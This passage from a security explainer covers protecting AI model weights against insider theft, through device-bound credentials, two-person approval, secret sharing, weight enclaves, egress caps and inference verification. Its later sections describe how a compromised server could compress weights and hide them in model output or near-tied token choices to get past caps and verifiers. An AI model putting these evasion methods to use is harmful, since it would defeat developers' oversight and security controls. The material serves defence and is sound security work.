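The symbol ‖ means the device joins the two pieces of data before signing. The server accepts the login only if Verify(pk, r ‖ a, σ) is true, where pk is the public key it has on file. Only the holder of sk can produce a signature that passes, and the signature doesn't reveal sk. Someone who records σ can't use it again, because the next login has a different r. The real server also rejects a signature made on a fake login page, because a is then the fake page's address. If logins had required such a device, Snowden couldn't have used the password he captured without also having the device.

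After the login, the server usually gives Ana's browser a session token so that she doesn't have to sign every request by hand. An ordinary token works for anybody who holds it, so Ben could skip the login by copying the token from Ana's laptop. Device binding prevents this by tying the token to a private key stored in the laptop's security chip. The laptop must prove that it holds the key each time it connects, so a copied token fails on any other machine. If the server also accepts only managed devices (computers the company configures and monitors), Ana can't register Ben's home computer as one of hers.

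Ana can still hand Ben her security key and her laptop. A PIN on the key doesn't help much, because she can tell him the PIN. A fingerprint check is better, since the key signs only after it recognizes a stored fingerprint, but many keys store several, so Ana could add one of Ben's. Most keys also accept a PIN when the fingerprint reader fails, and the standard signed reply shows the server only that some check succeeded, not which one. A developer that relies on fingerprints to prevent lending has to enrol them under supervision, block later additions and turn off the PIN.

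Short-lived tokens limit how long any of these failures lasts. A token copied at a random moment has, on average, half its life left, which is fifteen days for a thirty-day token and thirty minutes for a one-hour token. That is a large improvement for most purposes, but it may not be enough for weights, because thirty minutes can be long enough to copy more than a terabyte. Expiry therefore has to be combined with device binding and limits on how much data can leave.

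None of this ties an action to one person while the shared "oncall" account still exists. The developer can replace it by giving each of the six engineers their own account, which takes on the on-call role for the length of a shift. The engineers have the same powers as before, but the log now records who used them, and removing an engineer who leaves no longer disrupts the others' access. Accounts that only programs need should refuse human logins.

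People lose security keys, so there has to be a way to register new ones, and the Vituity case is relevant here too. If a help desk will register a new key for Ana's account after a phone call, an attacker can call and get their own key registered. An administrator who can register keys without anyone's approval can log in as Ana at any time. Giving each person a spare key at the start reduces the number of emergency replacements. Registering a replacement should require at least as much proof of identity as the first registration.

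### What the US government's highest level requires

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) define three levels of confidence that the person logging in controls the credential on file. The highest, Authentication Assurance Level 3, requires two different factors, such as a device and a PIN, and a login that resists phishing. One factor must be a private key that nobody can export from its hardware. This rules out "synced" passkeys, which copy private keys between a person's phone and computer. Users must log in again at least every twelve hours, and the guidelines recommend ending a session after fifteen minutes without activity.

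A developer could meet all of these requirements and account owners could still lend their access. Level 3 accepts a PIN in place of a fingerprint, so an owner can hand over the device and the PIN together, and it doesn't require a managed laptop. The guidelines work well against the threat they mainly address, which is impostors who act against the account's owner. A need-to-know system for weights has to start from Level 3 and add device binding, supervised fingerprint enrolment and much shorter sessions for the few accounts that can reach the files.

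### Making a lent credential expensive

Another approach deters lending without making it impossible. *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) describes credentials that let people prove they are entitled to something without revealing who they are. Lending is a serious problem for such a system because the operator can't tell from the log whom to punish. Under the paper's solution, "all-or-nothing" non-transferability, anyone who lends one credential gives away all their others too.

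In a simplified version of the scheme, Ana has a master secret x and a separate secret for each of her credentials, c₁ to cₙ. For every credential i, she publishes x encrypted with cᵢ and cᵢ encrypted with x. She also proves that these items contain what they should, without revealing the contents. The published items reveal nothing to someone who holds none of her secrets. But if Ana gives Ben c₁, he can decrypt x and then use x to decrypt all her other credential secrets. Ordinary definitions of secure encryption don't cover keys that encrypt one another in a loop, so Camenisch and Lysyanskaya defined and constructed a scheme that stays secure in this situation, which they called circular encryption.

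They also discussed tying a credential to a valuable secret from outside the system, such as the key to a bank account. A company can get a crude version of either idea without the mathematics by using the same security key for the weights and for its owner's payroll account and private files. Ana would then be more reluctant to leave her key with Ben, because he could use it to open her accounts and files too.

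If one secret unlocks both the model weights and an employee's personal accounts, she has a reason not to share it. But she may not mind a close friend reading her payslips, and an intelligence service can pay her enough to outweigh the risk. Linking the accounts also makes theft worse, since a thief who gets the secret gets everything. This seems a bad trade for weights, because theft of a credential is more likely than a loan that only the fear of losing a bank account would have prevented. Hardware that keeps the private key inside already stops the employee from handing over the secret itself.

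### The colleague who types what he is told

Suppose the developer has done all of this, so Ana's private key can't leave its chip and unlocks only with her fingerprint, her session works only on her managed laptop, and her token expires after ten minutes. Ben, who has no access, can still sit beside her and dictate commands if she agrees to log in and type them.

Binding a credential to Ana prevents it from moving to Ben, but it can't prevent Ana from using it on his behalf, because the server's checks can't distinguish what she does for herself from what she does for him. Every check correctly passes, since Ana is at her own laptop using her own grant. Cameras or software that recognizes her typing rhythm would only confirm that she is at the keyboard. Snowden's colleague came close to lending his access in this way when he typed his password at Snowden's terminal for access that he knew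 the agency had refused Snowden.

With binding, Ben needs Ana beside him, or at least at her keyboard, each time he wants access. The log names Ana for something she did, so she is unlikely to be believed if she blames a stolen password. This should discourage the casual lending that Hassidim and colleagues found, but it does little against a colleague who has taken a bribe or has already decided to resign.

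How much Ben gains also depends on what he wants. If he wants a secret document, he can read it over Ana's shoulder or photograph the screen. He can't do that with terabytes of weights, so he needs Ana to run an operation that moves the file. If her access allows only measurements, that is all he can get. If it allows copying, her login won't protect the weights from either of them, and the developer needs to require someone else's approval, as the NSA decided to do for some of its administrators' work after the Snowden leaks.

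## Requiring two people for sensitive operations

Two-person authorization allows an operation to run only after two authorized people have approved it. In many systems the requester counts as one of the two. If Ana asks to copy a checkpoint, someone else with the right to approve the copy must agree before it starts, and the system must reject any approval from Ana herself, including one from a second account in her name. Saltzer and Schroeder included the idea among their eight design principles in 1975 and gave the example of a bank safe-deposit box, which needs two keys.

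Two-person authorization requires two people to decide on the same act. Separation of duties, a different control that companies often use with it, divides a process into jobs and gives each job to a different person, who does it alone. For example, a developer might have one team run the storage that holds encrypted checkpoints and another team manage the encryption keys. A storage administrator then can't read the weights, but a key manager can still release a key without asking anybody.

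Review after the fact also involves a second person, who reads the log the next morning and asks about anything odd. It doesn't slow anyone down, and it works well for damage that a company can repair, but it does little if someone has already copied the weights out of the company's systems overnight.

### Withholding permission or splitting the key

The usual way to enforce the control is an approval workflow, a program that withholds a permission until the second person agrees. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes one for Google's cloud. Alice asks for a role and picks Bob from a list of colleagues qualified to approve it. The tool then creates a signed token that records Alice, Bob, the role, the resource and Alice's justification. Changing any field invalidates the signature, and the token expires after some hours.

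Bob is approving a role here, and a role can permit many actions. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, notes that companies often use two-person approval this broadly, for instance to let someone join a group with access to live systems. It recommends approving narrow actions where possible, because the approver then knows much more precisely what they are agreeing to. Approving "storage administrator for four hours" could let someone copy every checkpoint the company has, while approving "copy this checkpoint to that cluster, once" permits only that copy.

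Anyone who controls the server that runs an approval workflow can skip the approval. The alternative is to encrypt the checkpoint and split the key among several custodians (people whose approval or key share the operation needs), so that nobody has the whole key.

Simply cutting a key into pieces is a poor way to divide it among custodians. If eight custodians each hold 32 bits of a 256-bit key, seven of them can find the missing 32 bits by trying every possibility, which takes minutes on a laptop. If one custodian loses a piece, the other seven must run the same search to recover the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that avoids both problems.

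Take a toy example in which the secret is 11 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts, so 21 becomes 4. A program picks a random number from 0 to 16, in this case 5, and uses it as the slope of a line that has the secret as its value at zero:

f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

Each custodian gets one point on the line as a share:

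f(1) = 16, f(2) = 21 = 4, f(3) = 26 = 9 (mod 17)

The program then erases the line and the secret. To recover the secret, custodians 1 and 2 subtract their shares to get the slope, 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. The shares of custodians 1 and 3 are two steps apart and differ by 9 − 16 = −7, or 10 modulo 17, so the slope is again 10 / 2 = 5 and the secret is again 11.

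Custodian 1's share shows only that the secret plus the slope equals 16. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16. If it were 1, the slope would be 15. Each of the seventeen possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Because the program chose the slope at random, seeing the share doesn't change how likely each secret is. The modulus has to be a prime number so that the same is true of the other two shares. No amount of computing power would let a custodian work out the secret from one share. Real systems use a prime larger than any possible key. To require three custodians instead of two, the program uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

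The key is vulnerable when the custodians combine their shares, because the machine that combines them then has the whole key in its memory. A custodian who controls that machine can keep a copy of the key and use it later without the other custodians.

A hardware security module avoids this because it is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request without releasing them. For quorum approval, its owners register a public key for each custodian and set a rule such as "any two of three". When a request arrives, the module produces a message containing the exact operation and a fresh random number. Each custodian who agrees signs the message with a private key stored in their own security key. The module performs the operation only if it receives enough valid signatures on that message from different custodians. Nobody ever assembles the key, and the random number prevents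 anyone from reusing an old signature, as it does in a login with a security key. Some modules still use Shamir's method for backups, so that custodians can restore a master key if the device breaks.

### Copying a checkpoint from one cluster to another

Suppose Ana's team needs a two-terabyte checkpoint on a second cluster for fine-tuning. The developer requires approval from two of its three custodians. Ana isn't a custodian, so the copy takes three people, Ana and the two custodians who approve it.

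1. Ana files a request that names the checkpoint, the two clusters, an open work ticket and a deadline. The system identifies the checkpoint by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, because a name like "latest" may point to a different file by the time anyone approves.
2. The system sends the request to two custodians. Each reads it on their own device and signs the exact text. If Ana changes the destination afterwards, the text no longer matches the signatures and she has to start again.
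3. The hardware security module checks both signatures and the deadline. It then re-encrypts the checkpoint's key so that only the destination cluster can use it, once that cluster's hardware has proved which software it is running.
4. A transfer program with its own grant copies the encrypted file, which takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. Neither Ana nor the custodians ever receive the file or the key.
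5. Every step adds an entry, with the signatures, to a log that the storage administrators can't alter. A reviewer can compare the amount of data that left with the size of the file.

The developer now has two copies to protect, so the request should also say when the system will delete the new one.

### Who approves changes to the approval system?

An administrator of this system has easier ways to get around the two-person requirement than bribing two custodians. She could add two accounts of her own to the list of custodians, lower the required number from two to one, or install a version of the transfer program that skips the check. Like changes to access grants, each of these actions must require a second person's approval, or an administrator could bypass the requirement alone.

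Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the company enforces two-person review of its own software. Borg is the system that starts programs on Google's machines. Most code changes need approval from at least one engineer other than the author. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and signs a certificate listing the sources it used. Borg checks this certificate against the service's policy before giving the program the credentials it needs to reach data, even if the person starting the program is authorized to do so. Policy changes count as code changes, so they also need a reviewer. The components that do the checking must meet stricter automated requirements and are subject to some manual controls.

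Google says that human review before deployment suits some work badly, such as the iterative development of machine learning code, where it uses unspecified "alternative controls" instead. Researchers at a frontier developer spend much of their time on this kind of work, so the company can't copy Google's system wholesale. It could require a second reviewer for the few programs that read weights directly, and let researchers experiment freely elsewhere.

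Commercial products now include similar protection for administrators' settings. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* describes a feature of its data storage service that stops any single administrator from turning off multi-factor login or changing a customer's encryption keys. Google's office software has required a second administrator for some actions since 2024, and *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025) announced that administrators could choose which settings need one. An administrator who can make that choice alone can also remove the requirement for a second administrator.

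The approvers' computers are another shared weak point. Barrett and colleagues warn that employees of a large organization tend to use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who can take over one can probably take over several. The attacker could then make a request from one employee's machine and approve it from another's. To prevent this, Google sends very risky requests to a separate, locked-down phone, where the person who supposedly made the request has to confirm it. This does nothing against a dishonest requester, so Barrett and colleagues suggest combining it with a second person's approval. For weights, the custodians should probably use such a device too, since a compromised workstation could show them one request and have them sign another.

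### The chance of two corrupt custodians

Two-person authorization fails if both people are corrupt. Let n be the number of custodians and p the chance that any one of them is corrupt, and assume that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one corrupt custodian is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least two is

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With p at 1 percent, the results are:

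| Custodians | At least one corrupt | At least two corrupt | At least three corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% | 32% |

On these figures, a developer with 200 custodians that requires two approvals is worse off (60 percent) than one with 20 custodians that lets each act alone (18 percent). A second approval helps a great deal in a small group but much less in a large one.

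The 1 percent figure is invented, and nobody has a good one to replace it. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies insiders at nuclear sites, said at a 2017 panel that he and his colleague Matthew Bunn had realized that good empirical work on insider threats was lacking (CISAC 2017, transcript).

The table also overstates the danger in one respect, because two corrupt custodians still have to find each other. If the chances are independent, a corrupt custodian who approaches a colleague has a 99% chance of approaching an honest one, who may report the conversation.

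But independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. An intelligence service that has recruited two custodians can introduce them to each other, and friends may share a grievance or a cause. Suppose the 20 custodians form ten pairs of close friends, and that when one friend in a pair is corrupt, the other is too half the time. The chance that at least one pair is corrupt together is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 percent, roughly three times the figure in the table. Such a pair also wouldn't need to search for an accomplice. CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security* lists lessons that Sagan and Bunn drew from past cases, including not to assume that insider conspiracies are impossible.

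A requester who chooses her own approver, as Alice chooses Bob in JIT Access, can choose an accomplice. If the system instead picks at random from 19 other custodians, one of whom is her accomplice, she has about a 5 percent chance of getting him on each request. She could keep withdrawing requests until his name comes up, so the system needs to flag withdrawn requests. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating approval duty for much the same reason. However, a random custodian may know nothing about the requester's project and be less able to tell whether the request makes sense.

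### What the SL5 draft requires

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for two-person authorization of privileged commands, especially operations on the designated models or on the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian at the highest of the draft's five staff sensitivity levels. Staff at that level receive the most intensive monitoring and a new background check every 13 months. The two-person requirement is partly meant to make up for the limits of private vetting.

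The draft allows either a split key or an approval workflow as enforcement, and lets each developer decide which commands need two people. Both choices seem too lenient, because a workflow on a server that one administrator controls would satisfy the draft's wording, and so would a very short list of commands. At a minimum, the list should include every operation that copies or decrypts weights, and every change to the custodians, the required number of approvals or the software that counts approvals.

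### What auditors found at the NSA

The Snowden leaks gave the NSA a strong reason to adopt such controls. Starting in June 2013, it launched 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives against insider threats, and its director wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month, the agency told the House and Senate intelligence committees that 34 were complete.

Congress ordered the audit described in the DoD Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors selected seven initiatives that dealt with privileged access and checked them at four sites. The report was secret until June 2017, when the Defense Department released a redacted version in response to a freedom of information request, according to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* (2017).

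The DoD Inspector General found that the NSA had carried out two of the seven measures effectively. It had adopted a new model that sorted administrators into tiers, and it had counted its administrators, which led it to withdraw privileges from people who didn't need them. The agency had only partly carried out two more measures, which were two-person access to data centres and machine rooms and a two-stage login for administrators. The auditors saw server racks and other sensitive equipment left unlocked at three of the four sites, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. The two-stage login didn't cover all high-risk users.

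The agency had not effectively carried out the other three measures, which were using technology to monitor privileged users, reducing their number, and reducing the number of people authorized to move data on removable media. Before the leaks, it didn't know how many privileged users it had. Officials said they had counted them in a spreadsheet they no longer had. The agency then made some users reapply for their privileges and reported the result as a reduction, though the auditors thought it should have used that result as the baseline for further cuts. The number of privileged users rose steadily afterwards.

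NSA officials replied that they had moved fast because the danger was urgent, and called their progress "a good news story". The DoD Inspector General agreed that the agency had reduced some risks but said it should have had a strategy with ways to measure completion.

The audit is limited evidence about two-person authorization for weights, because it checked two-person control over rooms, not commands, and its four sites weren't a statistical sample. It is better evidence that organizations can announce security measures as complete before they are. A security agency that had just suffered an enormous leak counted partly finished initiatives as complete, and for a time it couldn't say how many privileged users it had. An AI developer that doesn't know how many privileged users it has (n) can't do the arithmetic above, even if its policy requires two-person control.

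### Approval by habit

Even a well-built system depends on the second person thinking about the request. A custodian who has approved forty legitimate requests in a morning will probably approve the forty-first. Barrett and colleagues also write that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing at their desk. They conclude that the system has little value if people can't comfortably say no.

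One proposal is to let approvers refer a doubtful approval to a security team afterwards, or to have someone independent audit a share of all approvals. For weights, both reviews would come too late to stop the copy, though they might deter the next one. It is better to let the custodian refer a request to the security team before approving it, without the requester knowing who referred it. A developer could also send unannounced test requests that custodians should refuse, as many companies do with fake phishing emails, and count how many are approved.

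Custodians are more attentive when they see few requests. If researchers have tools for running their experiments without reading the weights, requests to copy or decrypt a checkpoint should be rare. Forty requests a day suggest that the developer hasn't built those tools and is using two-person approval to make up for their absence.

### Sagan's guards

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that adding people to a security system can make it less secure. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan gave three reasons why this might backfire.

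Sagan called the first a common-mode error, a fault that disables every component at once. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains the argument using aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but every extra engine also adds to the chance that one catches fire and brings the plane down. Similarly, an extra guard may be working for the attackers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Sagan's other reasons were social shirking, in which people do less because they expect colleagues to do the work, and overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks.

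Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depended on the numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard, and the force did much better than Sagan's at its best and never collapsed. No public data showed which model was closer to the truth. Bunn added that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible, and that Russia used a three-person rule for its nuclear weapons guards.

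Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force using Sagan's hypotheses. Common-mode error made the system backfire, and shirking made that worse. Overcompensation did no harm by itself but left the system more exposed to common-mode error. A simulation like this can show that the argument is internally consistent, but not how strong the effects are in a real organization.

Sagan's argument applies only partly to two-person authorization, because a corrupt custodian still needs a second approval, whereas a corrupt guard may be able to open the gate alone. His point about common-mode error is therefore a reason to have few custodians, not to require fewer approvals.

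Shirking is the more serious problem. Suppose a custodian who decides alone catches 90 percent of improper requests, but two custodians who each count on the other to catch them catch only 60 percent apiece. Together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent, which is fewer than the one custodian caught alone. Requiring a second approval would still stop either custodian from granting access without the other. A developer can reduce shirking by hiding each custodian's decision until both have decided, and by giving them different things to check, such as whether the task needs the copy and whether the destination is on the approved list.

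### Emergencies and break-glass access

Requiring two people can delay the response to a service failure if custodians are asleep or traveling. NIST tells organizations to weigh this risk where public safety may need an immediate response.

A slightly larger group solves much of the problem. If each of three custodians is reachable 90 percent of the time, at least two of them are reachable 97.2 percent of the time. With five custodians, the figure is 99.95 percent. If each custodian has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two of the five are corrupt is still only about 0.1 percent. These figures again assume independence, but one power cut or company event can make all five unreachable.

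Break-glass access covers the remaining cases. It is an emergency route past normal approvals that raises an alarm and leads to a review. Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. Google's emergency route around its network access checks works only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security. Someone who overrides Google's check on unreviewed programs has to give a justification. The system then records a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service.

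Teams at Google may review the past week's break-glass events at a meeting. Colleagues know the work, so they can spot someone who keeps using break-glass access to reach something their job doesn't require. If people often use it for an ordinary task, the company should build a safer tool for that task. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture of careful review, breaking the glass can become routine.

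Emergency "break-glass" access lets one person act first and explain later. This suits a company whose main worry is an outage, but for model weights it defeats the purpose of two-person authorization. Developers should therefore limit what emergency access allows. An engineer fixing an outage may need to restart servers, return to an earlier model version or run an unreviewed repair program. She almost never needs to send weights somewhere new or take a key out of the hardware security module, so those operations should require two custodians even in an emergency. The most likely exception is the loss of a whole data centre, which a developer can prepare for by placing an encrypted copy of the weights at a second site in advance. An unreviewed repair program running next to the weights could still try to send them out, so limits on outgoing data have to stay in force during emergency access.

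## Letting people use weights without being able to copy them

A person can use a model without having its weight files, for example by sending a question to a server that returns the answer. Most work requires only this kind of access, so a developer can give people a permitted interface, which is software that accepts only certain requests, runs them on the servers that hold the weights, and returns only the results.

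The hard part is making sure that the results don't contain the weights. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes the general problem. A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its author. The program could write the data to a file that the author can read, hide it in the bill it legitimately sends, or vary its load on the machine so that another program can read a message from the changes. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel.

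Closing every covert channel is expensive. Lampson noted that a customer who can accept some leakage may find it cheaper to limit how much data the channels can carry. Such a limit suits model weights unusually well because they are so large. At one kilobyte a day, a password would leak quickly, but a two-terabyte model would take more than five million years.

### What each interface returns

The simplest interface takes text and returns text. It must block the other things an ordinary server offers, such as logins, file transfers and memory dumps. It should also limit access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. Testers like to see these probabilities, but they carry far more information about the weights than the text does. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 attack that used a model's customer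 interface to recover the exact weights of its final layer, one of many.

For fine-tuning, Ana submits training examples and a few settings, such as how many times to go through the examples. The job runs beside the weights and produces a new model, which stays there. Ana gets back the new model's name, which she uses to send it questions, and a record of the error during training. Ten thousand error readings at four bytes each take up 40 kilobytes. The interface must not release the new weights, because they are the old ones with small changes. It must also reject training code written by Ana, because that code could save a checkpoint wherever she liked.

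Studying a model's activations is much harder to support. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 3.2 megabytes per token, or 3.2 gigabytes for a 1,000-token document. The activations from about 625 such documents would take up as much space as a two-terabyte model, so a connection that can carry raw activations in bulk can also carry the weights.

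Activations can also reveal weights directly. Much of a layer's computation consists of multiplying its input x by a grid of weights W, giving y = Wx. Anyone with enough different pairs of x and y can solve for W, just as two equations can be enough to find two unknowns. This doesn't get around a limit on data volume, though, because the outputs needed to solve for W contain at least as many numbers as W does.

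The interface should therefore take the measurements inside and return a summary. But researchers want to run their own code, since a new question often needs a measurement nobody has programmed yet. Ana's program might report an average activation as a four-byte number. A version written to steal weights could return four bytes of them instead, and a reviewer who saw only the number couldn't tell. The dependable way to limit what unchecked code can leak is to cap the number of bytes it returns.

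Suppose 100 people may run any code on the weights, as under RAND's SL3 measures, and each can take out 20 megabytes a day, enough for many charts and tables. One dishonest researcher would need 274 years to remove two terabytes, while all 100 working together would need 1,000 days. The limit has to apply to each person rather than each job, or a researcher could get around it by submitting the same job ten thousand times. It also depends on personal credentials, because a researcher who used a colleague's login as well as her own could take out twice as much each day.

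### The weight enclave

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues put every machine that reads protected weights into a weight enclave, an isolated segment of a larger network that itself has no connection to the outside. Training, fine-tuning, interpretability work and ordinary use all run inside an enclave. Systems that don't need the weights stay in the larger network and send requests to the enclave.

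An enclave runs only software on an approved list, and each program must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it goes in. The draft bans interactive coding there. This will slow research, because researchers often explore a model by typing a line of code, looking at the result and typing another. If each approval takes a day, a measurement that needs thirty attempts takes a month. A researcher could save time by developing the code outside the enclave on a less sensitive model and submitting only the finished version, though a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

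The draft requires each enclave to be in a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. It also caps how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap enforced in hardware so that it holds even when other defences have failed and nobody has noticed the theft. An intruder who controlled every server in the enclave still couldn't send data over the network faster than the cap allows. They acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and call for other controls where that isn't so. They haven't yet settled on a value for the cap.

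The enclave is for a developer's own work. It can't serve customers because the draft's network has no publicly accessible parts. RAND's SL5 measures also isolate weights completely "except for production use". For that use, RAND recommended developing new devices similar to hardware security modules, but with an interface designed for machine learning.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

The time it takes to send a model through a capped connection is

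T = M / (c × R)

where M is the model's size in bits, c is how many times smaller the thief can make it by compression, and R is the cap in bits per second. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits.

| Cap | Two terabytes, uncompressed | Compressed fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

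These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance. Legitimate output shares that allowance, which partly helps the defender, because a thief who took all of it would cut everybody else off and somebody would complain. Taking only a tenth is less conspicuous, but with an allowance of 1 megabit a second, stealing the uncompressed model would then take 1,850 days.

The cap must also be high enough for legitimate output. Suppose an AI agent writes 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token, or 1,600 bits a second. A cap of 1 megabit a second then has room for 625 agents, and a developer that is automating its research may want many thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the output, such as combining results inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. If nine tenths of what the agents write is reasoning, removing it makes room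 for 6,250 agents. They also suggest sending out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside could carry out. Ordinary text compression would also help.

A large public service can't use a cap this way. Brown and colleagues assume that each user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users that comes to three terabytes a day, and under a cap high enough to allow that much output, an attacker could copy out a two-terabyte model in 16 hours.

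An egress limit also doesn't protect short secrets. A full description of a new training method, with code, might be 100 kilobytes, which takes less than a second to send under a cap of 1 megabit a second. The method can also leak without the network, through a conversation or a visible screen, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Encryption keys are even shorter, at around 32 bytes, so a developer that encrypts its weights has to protect the key by other means.

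### How far a thief can compress weights

Developers commonly run models compressed to a half or a quarter of their original size to save money. The compressed model has to run efficiently straight away. But a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with extra training.

Brown and colleagues tested how much this helps. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They call this sixteenfold compression, though their figures work out to nearly fourteenfold. They then retrained the compressed model on a billion tokens, about one seven-thousandth as many as its original training used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6 percent, about the same as guessing, so the compressed file must have kept the model's knowledge.

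The larger Qwen2-7B did worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, but its retraining used only a twentieth as much text, which may explain part of the loss. The paper also suggests that Meta's Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold, based on how close the compressed numbers were to the originals, but nobody tested whether the compressed model still worked. Sixteenfold compression seems a reasonable planning figure for now, and a hundredfold is possible but unproven.

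A factor of sixteen cuts the 185 days in the table to less than twelve. To restore the 185 days, a developer would have to lower the cap from 1 megabit a second to 62.5 kilobits a second, which is enough for 39 of the agents described above.

Brown and colleagues also modelled theft through a public service. In their scenario, the thief has taken over the servers of a model with 1.8 trillion weights, controls up to 200,000 customer accounts, and hides stolen data in up to a tenth of each reply. At the upper ends of these ranges, stealing the original weights through text alone takes 6,000 days, and stealing a copy compressed 32-fold takes 188 days. If each account also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed copy takes less than four days, because an image file is about 50 times larger than ten pages of text. With half an hour of video per account, it takes about seven minutes.

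If the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is 0.999ᵀ, with T in days. The thief's chance is about a quarter of 1 percent over 6,000 days and 83 percent over 188. The 0.1 percent is a guess, and the calculation keeps it fixed even if the thief sends more data, so the 83 percent figure is probably more useful as a warning than as an estimate. Brown and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, keeping the image and video systems on separate machines, so that the servers with the language model's weights send out only that model's output.

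Changing the weights themselves worked less well. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. A hidden signature recording where and when a copy was made survived further training, but it would only help trace a theft afterwards, and it was not tested against someone trying to remove it.

### The dispute over rate limits

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems with access to weights. Some thought such limits were extremely useful for preventing theft and that developers could apply them with little effect on legitimate use. Others thought the limits were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

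The supporters and sceptics may have had different systems in mind, although RAND doesn't report this. For a research enclave that returns text and small summaries, the supporters are mostly right on the arithmetic. For a public service, the sceptics are right about a single cap on the whole system, because any cap low enough to stop the weights from being copied out would cut off most customers.

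The remaining disagreement depends heavily on how far a thief could compress the weights. If a thief could shrink a two-terabyte model a hundredfold, they could copy it out in less than two days under a cap of 1 megabit a second, and supporters of the cap would have to accept much tighter limits on research. Anthropic has adopted egress controls anyway, which is some evidence that a frontier developer can work with them, though not that they would stop a theft.

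### Checking answers for hidden weights

A service that can't reduce how much text it sends can still check whether that text is what the model should have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a way to do this.

When a model generates text, software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same numbers from the same starting number, called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out what each token should have been. If a compromised server hides data by choosing other plausible tokens, its output won't match the expected tokens.

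In the design, a separate gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server picks logged answers at random and checks them against a trusted copy of the model. It feeds the finished text into that copy and computes the predictions for every position in one pass, which uses the hardware about three to five times more efficiently than generating the answer again would.

Even an honest server won't match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one is chosen. This happened at about 2 percent of positions in the experiments. The verifier has to accept either token there, so a thief can use the choice between them to carry information. If the verifier would accept k different tokens at a position, the choice can carry up to log₂ k bits. Usually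 k is 1 and the choice carries nothing, while a near-tie between two tokens carries one bit. If 2 percent of positions are near-ties, the thief gets about 0.02 bits per token, compared with 17 bits for a free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, it cut the rate at which a thief could extract data to less than 0.5 percent of the original. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends about a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

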